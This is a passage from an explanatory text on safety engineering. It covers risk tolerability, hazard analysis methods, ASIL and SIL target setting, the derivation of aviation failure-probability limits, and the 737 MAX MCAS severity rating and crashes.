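Gradual release partly answers both sides. Since 2022, the EU has limited most fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. If 1,500 vehicles ran for 12 hours a day and killed people at ten times the suggested rate, six or seven people would die in a year, a serious but limited mistake. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began lifting the cap in March with automated valet parking, which is limited to 30 km/h. The motoring federation FIA is similarly cautious about the UN rules. In its *First UN Global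 Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), FIA's advocacy director calls them the beginning of an evolving framework and says they do not definitively validate the technology.

### Putting a price on lives

The £2 million in the plant example makes many people uncomfortable. Critics say that a life has no price and that a company could use such a figure to justify letting people die. Economists reply that the figure measures what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. Any safety budget implies such a figure, and stating it lets others challenge it.

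This reply leaves a problem of fairness, because poorer people can afford to pay less for safety. Governments can avoid this problem by using the same value for everyone. Under the British framework, a company also cannot normally justify a risk in the unacceptable region by citing the cost of reducing it.

Economists also object to ALARP. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* explains that conventional cost-benefit analysis supports a safety measure only if the benefit at least equals the cost, while some regulators demand measures that cost far more than their benefit. The £200,000 circuit costs £11 million per death prevented. If another measure prevented deaths for £2 million each, the same money could save more than five times as many lives.

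However, the plant's owner has no obligation to spend the savings on safety elsewhere, and the workers would still face the risk. The benefit is also only an estimate, and for software it can be badly wrong. If the shutdown program fails on one demand in a hundred, rather than the one in a thousand assumed in the calculation, the circuit's benefit rises to £360,000, and it is worth its £200,000 cost even by ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

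## Finding the dangerous failures and rating their severity

Once a regulator has set a limit on risk, engineers must find the failures that could breach it. In a hazard analysis, they list what a system does, work out how each function could go wrong, trace the effects and rate their severity. The rating determines how rare the failure must be and how much work goes into preventing it. Boeing underrated the severity of one 737 MAX malfunction, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

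### Asking how each function can fail

The machine with the rotating blade has one obvious safety function, which is to stop the blade within a second of the cover rising 5 mm. Analysts check every function against the same short list of failures.

| Failure | On the blade machine | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The cover opens and the blade keeps spinning | The operator could lose a hand |
| Wrong | The motor loses power but the brake stays off | The blade coasts for several seconds and could still injure |
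| Late | The brake acts after three seconds | A quick operator could reach the moving blade |
| Early | The blade stops when the cover has risen only 1 mm | Vibration keeps interrupting the work |
| Unrequested | The blade stops while the cover is shut | The workshop loses production |

Even the last two failures can create a hazard, because an operator tired of false stops may tape the cover switch down. Analysts therefore need to trace each failure past its first effect. They also need a complete list of functions, because an analyst who considered only the interlock would miss an unrequested start, which is as dangerous as a failed stop when someone is cleaning the blade.

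In aviation, this exercise is called a functional hazard assessment. The FAA wants manufacturers to prepare it early and update it as the design develops. Analysts must also consider functions together, because failures that are minor or major on their own can be catastrophic in combination. The method shows which failures matter before anyone has chosen the hardware, but not what would cause them, and its completeness depends on the analysts' experience.

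### Aviation's five severity classes

The FAA's classes cover effects on the aircraft, the people aboard and the crew's ability to cope.

| Class | Aircraft and occupants | Flight crew |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No extra workload |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Slightly more work |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, distress, possibly injuries | Significantly more work, or conditions that impair efficiency |
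| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Too distressed or overloaded to perform tasks reliably |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation |

Failures with no safety effect have no probability limit. Each other class has its own limit, and the one for catastrophic failures is the strictest. The boundary between major and hazardous failures depends heavily on a judgement about whether the crew would be busy or overwhelmed.

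Analysts may assume that the crew will respond correctly to a failure if it is easy to recognise and the response needs no exceptional skill or strength. The FAA's 2024 guidance adds that they should consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and that crew action is no substitute for sound design.

### Tracing the causes

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take each component in turn, list the ways it can fail and work out what each failure would do to the whole system. On the blade machine, they would notice that the cover switch can stick in the shut position and that the program has no other way to detect an open cover, so a fault in that one switch is enough to leave the blade spinning.

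Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is good at exposing single points of failure, and hidden failures that matter only when something else goes wrong. It is weaker at finding dangerous combinations of failures, because engineers consider failures one at a time. The FAA says it is impractical to apply FMEA to every part of a modern microcircuit, so engineers often analyse whole functions instead. To be safe, they may then assume that every failure of a function has the harmful effect they are investigating.

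A fault tree works in the opposite direction. Engineers start with an outcome, such as a blade spinning under an open cover, and work down through its possible causes. They join causes with OR if any one of them is enough, and with AND if all of them are needed. Suppose the maker adds a second cover switch, and the program should stop the blade when either switch opens. The switches can now cause the outcome only if both stick, so they go under an AND. But the program still ignores both switches while something holds down the start button, and that fault is enough by itself. The tree shows that the second switch does not fix the machine's main weakness.

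An AND gate also gives less protection than it seems to if a single cause, such as sawdust, can jam both switches. The FAA therefore expects a separate check that failures assumed to be independent really are. Like FMEA, a fault tree contains only the causes someone thought of.

Systematic process failures, in which every part works as designed, need a different approach. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find them. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that issue commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to:

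- withhold it
- give it
- give it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stop it too soon or continue it too long

Analysts then look for reasons why a controller might take an unsafe action, such as false or missing feedback. In the 1993 Warsaw accident, the unsafe action was withholding the thrust reversers from an aircraft that had already landed. An analyst would ask how the software could treat a landed aircraft as still flying. This could happen if the aircraft landed with weight on only one main landing gear strut.

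STPA gives no probabilities, so it cannot show that a design meets a numerical target. It can also list hundreds of unsafe actions without ranking them, and analysts still have to imagine when an action would be dangerous. Engineers therefore tend to use it alongside FMEA and fault trees.

### A car that brakes for no reason

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 also deals mainly with malfunctions, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers risks that do not come from a faulty component (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*). Under ISO 26262, engineers score each hazardous event on three scales.

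| Score | Severity | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare | At least 99% of people could avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | At least 90% could |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | 1% to 10% | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | (not used) | Over 10% | (not used) |

A lookup table in the standard converts the three scores into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets the rigour of the development work. Adding the scores gives the same level as the table. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

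Suppose an emergency braking system brakes hard on a motorway with nothing ahead and another car close behind. A rear collision at motorway speed could kill, so severity is 3. If the car spends 5% of its driving time on a motorway with another vehicle that close behind, exposure is 3. The driver behind has to avoid the crash, and if fewer than 90% of such drivers would manage it, controllability is also 3. The ratings add up to 9, which corresponds to ASIL C.

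The same malfunction in slow town traffic might score 1 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, for a total of 8, which corresponds to ASIL B. The system must meet the stricter of the two levels, so unintended braking gets ASIL C.

A one-point change on any scale moves the ASIL by one level. If the engineers claimed that 99% of following drivers would react in time, the controllability score would fall to 1 and the motorway case would drop to ASIL A. They could also lower the exposure score artificially by splitting motorway driving into wet and dry, day and night, until each situation was rare. ISO 26262 does not allow them to describe situations so finely that the ASIL drops inappropriately. They can legitimately lower the rating by changing the design, for instance by limiting how hard and how long the system can brake.

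### How Boeing rated MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, in reshaped housings. Boeing found that the engines and housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. To counter this, Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, explains how MCAS worked. The system activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. It then lowered the nose by moving the stabilizer, the adjustable horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse this with their electric trim switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. The aircraft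 had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS.

Boeing first assessed the danger of an unwanted MCAS activation in late 2012, when MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. It tested one in a flight simulator and rated it major, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' report on the first crash. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to improve handling near a stall at low speed and raised its limit there to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. It reviewed the rating and left it at major.

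KNKT's account of that review is inconsistent. Its factual section says that Boeing evaluated the full low-speed movement in the simulator and rated it minor, but its analysis says that no simulator test reached 2.5 degrees. Either way, Boeing treated the high-speed case as the critical one, and the limit at high speed had barely changed.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would easily recognise unwanted stabilizer movement, pull back on the control column, promptly trim away the force on it and follow a memorised procedure if necessary. FAA guidance supported this assumption and a reaction time of three seconds. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, adds one second for recognising the problem. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabilizer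 would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought pilots could handle. If no pilot intervened, it would move the full 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) found no studies supporting the reaction times that the FAA assumes for pilots. The three-second assumption dates back decades, to when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots know which failure is coming, and a NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer to react, even when they expected the event.

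The simulator tests also made the pilots' job too easy. Boeing moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. A false angle-of-attack reading would also have set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single activation because they expected pilots to trim out each movement.

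### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Denpasar with a newly fitted left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric trim, and the aircraft landed safely in Jakarta. Afterwards, he reported the disagreeing instruments but not the stick shaker or his use of the switches.

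A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning. When MCAS first activated, the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds, but MCAS moved the stabilizer for ten seconds before he used the trim switches. It activated more than 20 times in six minutes during the last part of the flight. The captain kept countering it, then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little and ended up pulling with 103 pounds of force, well above the 75 pounds that regulations allow for short periods with two hands. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

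On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right one. This crew knew about the cutout switches and appears to have used them, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the control column. Flight data suggest that the electric trim was on again shortly before the crash. MCAS activated once more, and all 157 people on board died. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that authorities around the world grounded the aircraft that month.

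### What the official reviews found

NTSB concluded that Boeing's assessment had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. Boeing had considered the cutout switches available but unnecessary, but KNKT found that pilots needed them once activations repeated. KNKT called the assumptions about crew response "incorrect and inconsistent" with a major rating, as quoted by the aviation site AirlineRatings. KNKT also faulted the airline's maintenance, its crew's coordination and a component supplier, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

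According to JATR, nobody had corrected the rating partly because Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessments as MCAS changed, and had never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it gave the FAA. The FAA had delegated many approvals to Boeing employees and knew too little about MCAS to judge the work independently. Boeing had also removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew manual, so the FAA's training specialists did not fully know about the system and pilots had no chance to learn about it.

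The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes an early warning from a simulator session, in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic".

Some critics think even Boeing's own method should have led to a higher rating. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a specialist blog post, argues that the malfunction should have been rated hazardous because pilots had more to do than on earlier Boeing airliners, where pulling back on the column was enough to stop a runaway stabilizer. MCAS overrode that protection, so pilots also had to use the trim switches within the same three seconds. The flight data support this argument, because both Lion Air captains pulled back quickly but neither crew trimmed consistently.

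### Software that met its specification

MCAS did what Boeing had specified. When it received a high angle-of-attack reading, it moved the stabilizer nose-down, and it did so again when the reading stayed high. Tests against those requirements would have found nothing wrong, and more careful programming would have produced the same behaviour.

The requirements were at fault because they did not make MCAS compare the two sensors or limit repeated activations, both of which Boeing added in its later redesign. STPA is suited to finding this kind of omission because analysts using it would have asked when a nose-down command is dangerous and what false information could cause one. It is less clear whether Boeing's analysts would have found the right answers in 2012.

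### How one rating lowers later requirements

Because Boeing had rated the malfunction major, it only had to show that the systems supporting MCAS met the standard for a major failure, which allowed a failure probability 100 times higher than the standard for a hazardous one. The rating also meant that Boeing did not have to carry out an FMEA or build a fault tree for unwanted MCAS activation. KNKT believes that an FMEA could have revealed the dependence on a single sensor. Under current FAA guidance, the hazard assessment also determines how rigorously engineers must develop each function, so a low rating can reduce scrutiny of the requirements.

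The FAA does not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out the single-sensor design. A hazardous rating would still have permitted a single sensor, but the stricter probability limit would have been hard to meet with a sensor exposed on the fuselage.

### How a reviewer can detect a wrong rating

A reviewer can start by rating the failure again as if nobody responds. With MCAS, the stabilizer would run to its limit and the aircraft could crash, so the major rating depended almost entirely on the pilots' response. That alone doesn't make the rating wrong, because similar assumptions had worked on Boeing airliners for 60 years, and analysts who could never rely on pilots would have to rate many manageable failures as catastrophic.

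The reviewer should ask for evidence of how pilots respond to the failure, ideally from trials in which ordinary airline crews face it without advance notice and with every alarm sounding. If a manufacturer cannot validate such an important assumption about pilots' response, the FAA expects it to add a safety margin or show that the conclusion holds without the assumption.

Comparing documents can reveal other errors. The original safety assessment gave a limit of 0.6 degrees, but the aircraft's actual limit was 2.5 degrees. A reviewer could spot that discrepancy without expertise in aerodynamics. Reviewers should also examine old parts that a new function relies on. The angle-of-attack sensors were unchanged from the previous 737, so they fell outside a certification process that focused on changes and the areas they affected. JATR recommended that the process also cover areas that affect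 a change.

Ratings just below a threshold deserve particular attention. Major was the highest class that did not require an FMEA or a fault tree, so a manufacturer had a reason to rate a failure no higher, whether or not anyone acted on it. In the braking example, a reviewer should look hardest at any claim that 99% of following drivers would react in time. That claim would lower the requirement from ASIL C to ASIL A and, like Boeing's rating, it is a prediction about how surprised people will behave.

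## Calculating the failure-rate target for a function

Once engineers know how severe a failure would be, they can calculate how often it can be allowed to happen. Aircraft designers start with the total risk allowed for the aircraft and divide that risk among the failures that could destroy it. Process engineers usually take one accident at a time and work out how much risk the software must remove after the other safeguards have reduced it. Both calculations are simple, and most of the difficulty is in their assumptions.

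### The origin of one in a billion

The idea behind the aviation limit is older than the number. When the FAA (2024) revised the American rules, it noted that they had used "extremely remote" as early as 1945, and later "extremely improbable", for a failure so unlikely that nobody expects it on any airliner in service.

The number came from Concorde. By the FAA's account, British regulators in the 1960s put the probability of a severe accident at about one in a million flight hours, and roughly estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of such accidents. The full derivation has four steps:

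1. The rate of severe accidents from all causes is 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.
2. The systems' share is 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.
3. An aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever combination of failures produces it.
4. Each condition may therefore have a probability of at most 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

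The Concorde standard stopped at the second step. It limited all catastrophic conditions together to 10⁻⁷ and set no limit for individual conditions. During certification, the regulators found it burdensome to analyse every hazard just to check the total, so they added the last two steps when they wrote the Concorde rules into Britain's general requirements. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982.

A more common account appears in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's rules for large aircraft. It has the same four steps but presents the first as historical evidence, without mentioning Concorde. It also says that regulators assumed the 100 conditions "arbitrarily". *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) starts from a 1970s rate of about four accidents per million hours. A tenth of that is 4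 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which regulators tightened to 10⁻⁷ to make flying safer.

All three accounts arrive at 10⁻⁹, but they imply different safety goals. In EASA's version, systems on new aircraft need only be as safe as those on old ones, while in Vincent's they must be four times safer. The FAA's version dates the 10⁻⁷ limit to the 1960s, so the limit can hardly have come from 1970s accident rates.

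### What each severity class allows

The limit loosens by a factor of 100 with each step down in severity. The last column applies each limit to the fleet from an earlier example, 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Severity | FAA's term for the permitted probability | Limit per flight hour | Failures in the fleet at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | None | No limit |
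| Minor | Probable | 10⁻³ | 3,000 a year |
| Major | Remote | 10⁻⁵ | 30 a year |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ | One every 3.3 years |
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ | One every 333 years |

Each limit applies to one failure condition, so an aircraft with 50 major conditions could have major failures at 50 times the rate in the table. Manufacturers do not have to calculate a probability for minor conditions, because the FAA assumes that ordinary industry practice is good enough.

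The FAA says that these values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". They are used to judge what the FAA calls statistically controllable hazards. A calculated value of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen, so a manufacturer cannot use a calculation to dismiss a failure that has already occurred in service.

Engineers can calculate how often worn or broken parts will cause a failure condition, but the FAA relies mainly on rigorous development to deal with mistakes in requirements, design and code. When people say that flight control software must meet 10⁻⁹, they are usually giving the limit for the failure condition it could cause, not a rate calculated for the program itself.

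### The ban on single failures

The design must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition, whatever its calculated probability. If the loss of one valve would destroy the aircraft, the design is unacceptable even if the valve fails only once in 10¹² hours, a rate a thousand times lower than the numerical limit. The only exception is a failure that any knowledgeable engineer would agree would not occur, and the manufacturer may not use probabilities to argue for that exception.

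The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A second flight computer running the same program would therefore not satisfy the rule.

A further rule covers pairs of failures in which one can stay hidden for more than one flight. The probability that the hidden failure is present may be at most one in 1,000. In an FAA example with 2.5-hour flights, the hidden failure arises 4 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so the probability that it is present can reach 4 × 10⁻³. The second failure has a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight. The probability of both is 10⁻⁹ per flight, which is within the limit for the combination, but the design still fails because the hidden failure is too likely to be present. Checking every 250 hours would reduce that probability to the permitted one in 1,000.

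The MathPages article *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* shows why it matters how long a failure stays hidden. Suppose that seven times in the life of a fleet, a hidden failure leaves an aircraft one further failure from disaster. If mechanics check for it every ten flights, 70 flights take place in that state, but with the same failure rate and a check every 10,000 flights, 70,000 do.

MathPages also argues that the FAA's 2024 guidance garbled the formula for such cases, so that it cannot be calculated as written. It disputes the FAA's advice to divide the probability of a landing-only failure by one hour, because the division is only meant to make aircraft with different flight lengths comparable. They disagree partly about whether to limit the danger of each landing, as the FAA's method does, or the danger for a given distance travelled, as MathPages favors.

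### Does an airliner have 100 catastrophic conditions?

If a modern airliner had 1,000 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total would be 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. That is ten times the Concorde limit, and as high as the 1960s estimate for accidents from all causes. Each condition would need a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ to bring the total back down to the Concorde limit.

The number of failure conditions depends heavily on how engineers describe them. Vincent says only a few exist at the level of the whole aircraft, such as unrecoverable loss of control or the loss of all cockpit displays while flying in cloud. Engineers who work system by system will list many more. A manufacturer that split one condition into ten could claim ten times the allowance without changing the aircraft.

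Regulators of smaller aircraft treat the number of failure conditions as an assumption to check. The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) repeats the derivation for light single-engine aircraft, starting from a fatal accident rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour in poor visibility. A tenth of that, divided among ten conditions, gives 10⁻⁶ each. Under this guidance, complex aircraft with considerably more than ten conditions may need lower limits. EASA's *Equipment, systems, and installations* (2015), which covers certain drones, also has a limit of 10⁻⁶ based on about ten conditions, and tells applicants to consult the agency early if that assumption is wrong.

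For airliners, the FAA has kept the Concorde values because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable. The accident record supports that judgment. If the average flight lasts 2.5 hours, the recent rate of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights is about 7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour from all causes, which is less than the Concorde standard allowed for systems alone. Even if airliners have far more than 100 catastrophic conditions, most of those conditions must occur at rates well below their limits. But an industry average can hide one bad type, such as the 737 MAX.

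The size of modern fleets is a stronger objection than the count. Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, quotes a 1982 book in which Lloyd and Tye explain what the 10⁻⁷ total was meant to achieve. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have one catastrophic system failure in "30 odd years", which they considered close to "virtually never". Ladkin points out that Boeing has now delivered more than 11,000 737s.

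A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have three such failures a year at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Even at 10⁻⁹, a single failure condition would have about a 53 percent chance of occurring at least once in 25 years. That is hard to reconcile with the FAA's definition of "extremely improbable" as a failure not expected in the whole life of all aircraft of the type.

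### From flight hours to demands

Some aircraft systems act only in an emergency, and their targets require a different calculation. The FAA lets manufacturers assume that a fire starts in a cargo compartment 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ times per flight hour. If an uncontrolled fire would be catastrophic, the fire protection system may fail with this probability:

10⁻⁹ / (3.5 × 10⁻⁸) = 0.029

A system that failed in one fire out of 35 would therefore meet the calculated target, but the FAA does not accept such a system. In the limited cases where it allows a protective system with no backup, any single failure that disables the system must meet the requirements for a major failure condition.

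### The reactor's overpressure shutdown

Chemical plants often have several safeguards against the same accident. Engineers use layer of protection analysis to assign each one a share of the required risk reduction. They estimate how often a dangerous situation will arise, multiply by the probability that each existing safeguard fails, and compare the result with the frequency they can tolerate. If the result is too high, the safeguard they are designing must reduce it to the tolerable level.

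Consider a reactor that could burst if its pressure rises too far. A spring-loaded relief valve opens at high pressure and vents the contents safely. The plant also wants an automatic shutdown, in which a program reads a pressure sensor and closes the valve that feeds chemicals into the reactor. Either safeguard can prevent a burst by itself. The calculation for the shutdown is:

1. Overpressure arises 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average.
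2. The relief valve fails one time in 100, so without the shutdown the reactor would burst 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³ times a year.
3. The company tolerates a burst frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year.
4. The shutdown's probability of failure on demand (PFD) must be no more than 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻³.

The shutdown must therefore work on 99.9 percent of demands. Without the relief valve, its PFD could be no more than 10⁻⁶ / 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, meaning it would have to work on 99.999 percent of demands. Adding a simple mechanical valve that fails one time in 100 raises the software's allowable PFD by a factor of 100.

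The tolerable frequency comes from the company's policy and the regulator's limits. If a burst would kill one worker who was always nearby, a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year would put that worker's risk at the edge of HSE's broadly acceptable region. If a burst could kill several people, the company might choose 10⁻⁷ a year, which would require the shutdown's PFD to fall to 10⁻⁴.

### Dividing the target among the parts

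The 10⁻³ covers the entire shutdown, from the sensor to the valve. If any part fails, the feed keeps flowing, so the parts' probabilities must add up to no more than 10⁻³. One possible division is:

| Part of the shutdown | Allowed PFD |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Logic hardware | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Software | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Feed valve and its actuator | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | 10⁻³ |

No formula dictates these shares. The valve and actuator get the most because moving parts stick, especially if they go unused for years. The software gets a tenth of the allowed failures, so it must work on 99.99 percent of demands, while the whole function needs 99.9 percent. A supplier who promised only 99.9 percent for the software would use up the function's entire allowance.

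Regular testing helps the hardware meet its share. If a valve develops hidden dangerous failures at a rate λ and the plant tests it at intervals of T, its average PFD is roughly λT / 2. For a valve that sticks once in 1,000 years and is tested every year, the PFD is 0.001 × 1 / 2, or 5 × 10⁻⁴. Testing it every six months would halve that.

The same formula does not work for software, because software does not wear out between tests. Evidence for the software's share has to come from new and realistic demands, and a claim of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand at 95 percent confidence requires about 30,000 of them without a failure.

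### Placing the results in the SIL bands

IEC 61508 uses one scale of safety integrity levels (SILs) for low-demand functions, which are called on at most once a year, and another for high-demand and continuous functions.

| Level | Low demand: PFD | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
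| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The scales differ by a factor of 10,000, close to the 8,760 hours in a year. A function that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in 1,000 therefore ranks about the same on both.

The reactor shutdown faces a demand every ten years, so it belongs on the low-demand scale. Its target PFD of exactly 10⁻³ is the lowest in SIL 2, and anything lower counts as SIL 3. If the specification gave only "SIL 2", a supplier could deliver a PFD just under 10⁻², almost ten times too high. The specification should state the target PFD as well as the level, or require SIL 3.

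Without the relief valve, the target of 10⁻⁵ is at the strictest end of SIL 4. Most plants would do better to add another safeguard or change the process than to try to build a shutdown that reliable. Aircraft designers do not use SILs, but a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would be at the strictest end of SIL 4 on the continuous scale.

The levels apply to complete safety functions. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, points out that IEC 61508 sets no such explicit numerical requirement for software, because it treats software failures as systematic. The software's share of 10⁻⁴ is therefore the plant's own design figure. It is still useful, because leaving software out of the budget would mean assuming that the program was perfect.

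### Counting dependent safeguards as independent

The reactor calculation multiplies the relief valve's failure probability by the shutdown's, which is correct only if the two fail independently. The US National Academies warn that assuming independence generally underestimates the probability of an accident and can create a false sense of security. When any one failure is enough, as with the sensor, hardware, software and valve, adding their shares slightly overestimates the risk, which is a safe error.

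Suppose residue from the chemicals can block both the relief valve's inlet and the small pipe leading to the pressure sensor. If this happens on one overpressure in 10,000, the calculation changes as follows:

- Independent failures defeat both safeguards with probability 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵.
- The shared blockage adds 10⁻⁴, for a total of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.
- The reactor bursts 0.1 × 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times a year.

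This is 11 times the tolerable frequency. Better software would hardly help, because even a perfect program would receive a false reading from the blocked sensor.

A safeguard can also fail because of the same fault that caused the emergency. Suppose the reactor's ordinary pressure controller uses the same sensor as the shutdown, and a quarter of overpressures begin when that sensor reads too low. The shutdown will miss all of these, so its PFD is at least 0.25 and the reactor will burst at least 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, 250 times the tolerable frequency. A separate sensor for the shutdown would remove this problem, though two sensors of the same model could share a defect.

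Counting a human operator as another safeguard would relax the shutdown's PFD target from 10⁻³ to 10⁻² if the operator responds correctly to a pressure alarm nine times in ten. But the alarm may use the same sensor as the shutdown, and the operator may have only seconds to act. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Plants that do estimate this probability for their operators should be able to show that the operator has time, training and a separate source of information.

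### Choosing the wrong demand mode

Engineers can also make a function look better than it is by using the wrong scale. Suppose another reactor overheats every month, and its shutdown has a PFD of 5 × 10⁻³. On the low-demand scale, this appears to be SIL 2. But 12 demands a year make it a high-demand function:

12 × 5 × 10⁻³ = 0.06 failures a year, or about 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

On the correct scale, the shutdown is only SIL 1. The device is the same in both calculations, but the low-demand scale does not account for how often the plant relies on it. A function can also change modes after installation if a change to the plant's process makes demands more frequent.

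The opposite mistake is to give a PFD to software that runs all the time. The program that normally controls the reactor's temperature runs continuously, and its failure may cause the overpressure. Its contribution belongs in the first line of the calculation, as a frequency. If it were the only cause, 0.1 overpressures a year would correspond to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, slightly worse than SIL 1. Under IEC 61508, a plant may claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for an ordinary control system only if it develops that system as a safety function.

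### False precision

A target of exactly 99.9 percent looks more certain than it is. Suppose the plant's engineers admit that each of their two estimates could be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction. Overpressure could then arise between 0.03 and 0.3 times a year, and the relief valve could fail between 0.3 and 3 percent of the time. The required PFD could be anywhere in this range:

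- In the best case, 10⁻⁶ / (0.03 × 0.003) = 1.1 × 10⁻², which is SIL 1.
- In the worst case, 10⁻⁶ / (0.3 × 0.03) = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3.

The two estimates are unlikely to both be wrong by that much in the same direction, but even one unfavourable error would move the target into SIL 3. If SIL 3 costs little more than SIL 2, the plant should probably build to SIL 3 rather than spend months refining its estimates. If the difference is large, better data on the relief valve may be worth paying for.

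The FAA allows for some of this uncertainty in its limits. It describes each one as "on the order of" a power of ten, because data on component failures are rarely precise. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, it may accept a calculated result up to three times the stated limit, so a result of 3 × 10⁻⁹ can meet a limit of 10⁻⁹. Given that margin, the difference between 0.98 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.02 × 10⁻⁹ is not worth arguing over.

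Operating experience can show that an estimate was wrong. Vincent complains that aviation has no systematic process for checking a safety assessment's assumptions throughout an aircraft's life, although new aircraft can supply the data cheaply. A chemical plant can start by counting its overpressures. If the reactor has two in its first three years, the estimate of 0.1 a year is probably wrong, since that rate would produce two or more in only about 4 percent of three-year periods. At two every three years, the shutdown's PFD would have to be 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, nearly seven times stricter than the original target.

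## Choosing a standard and a level of rigour

The reactor shutdown software may fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but a programmer cannot write code to a specified probability of failure. For stricter targets, nobody can even measure the failure rate before the software enters service. A table in IEC 61508, reproduced by Daniels and Tudor, shows how long software would have to run without failure to support each safety integrity level. For functions that run continuously at the strictest level, this is three billion hours at 95 percent confidence, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

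Standards therefore translate the reliability target into tasks for developers. Engineers assign a grade based on the danger identified in the hazard analysis, and the standard lists the tasks required for that grade. The committee that wrote the standard chose these tasks by judgement, because no calculation shows that a given set of reviews and tests leads to one failure in a billion hours.

### Aviation's levels A to E

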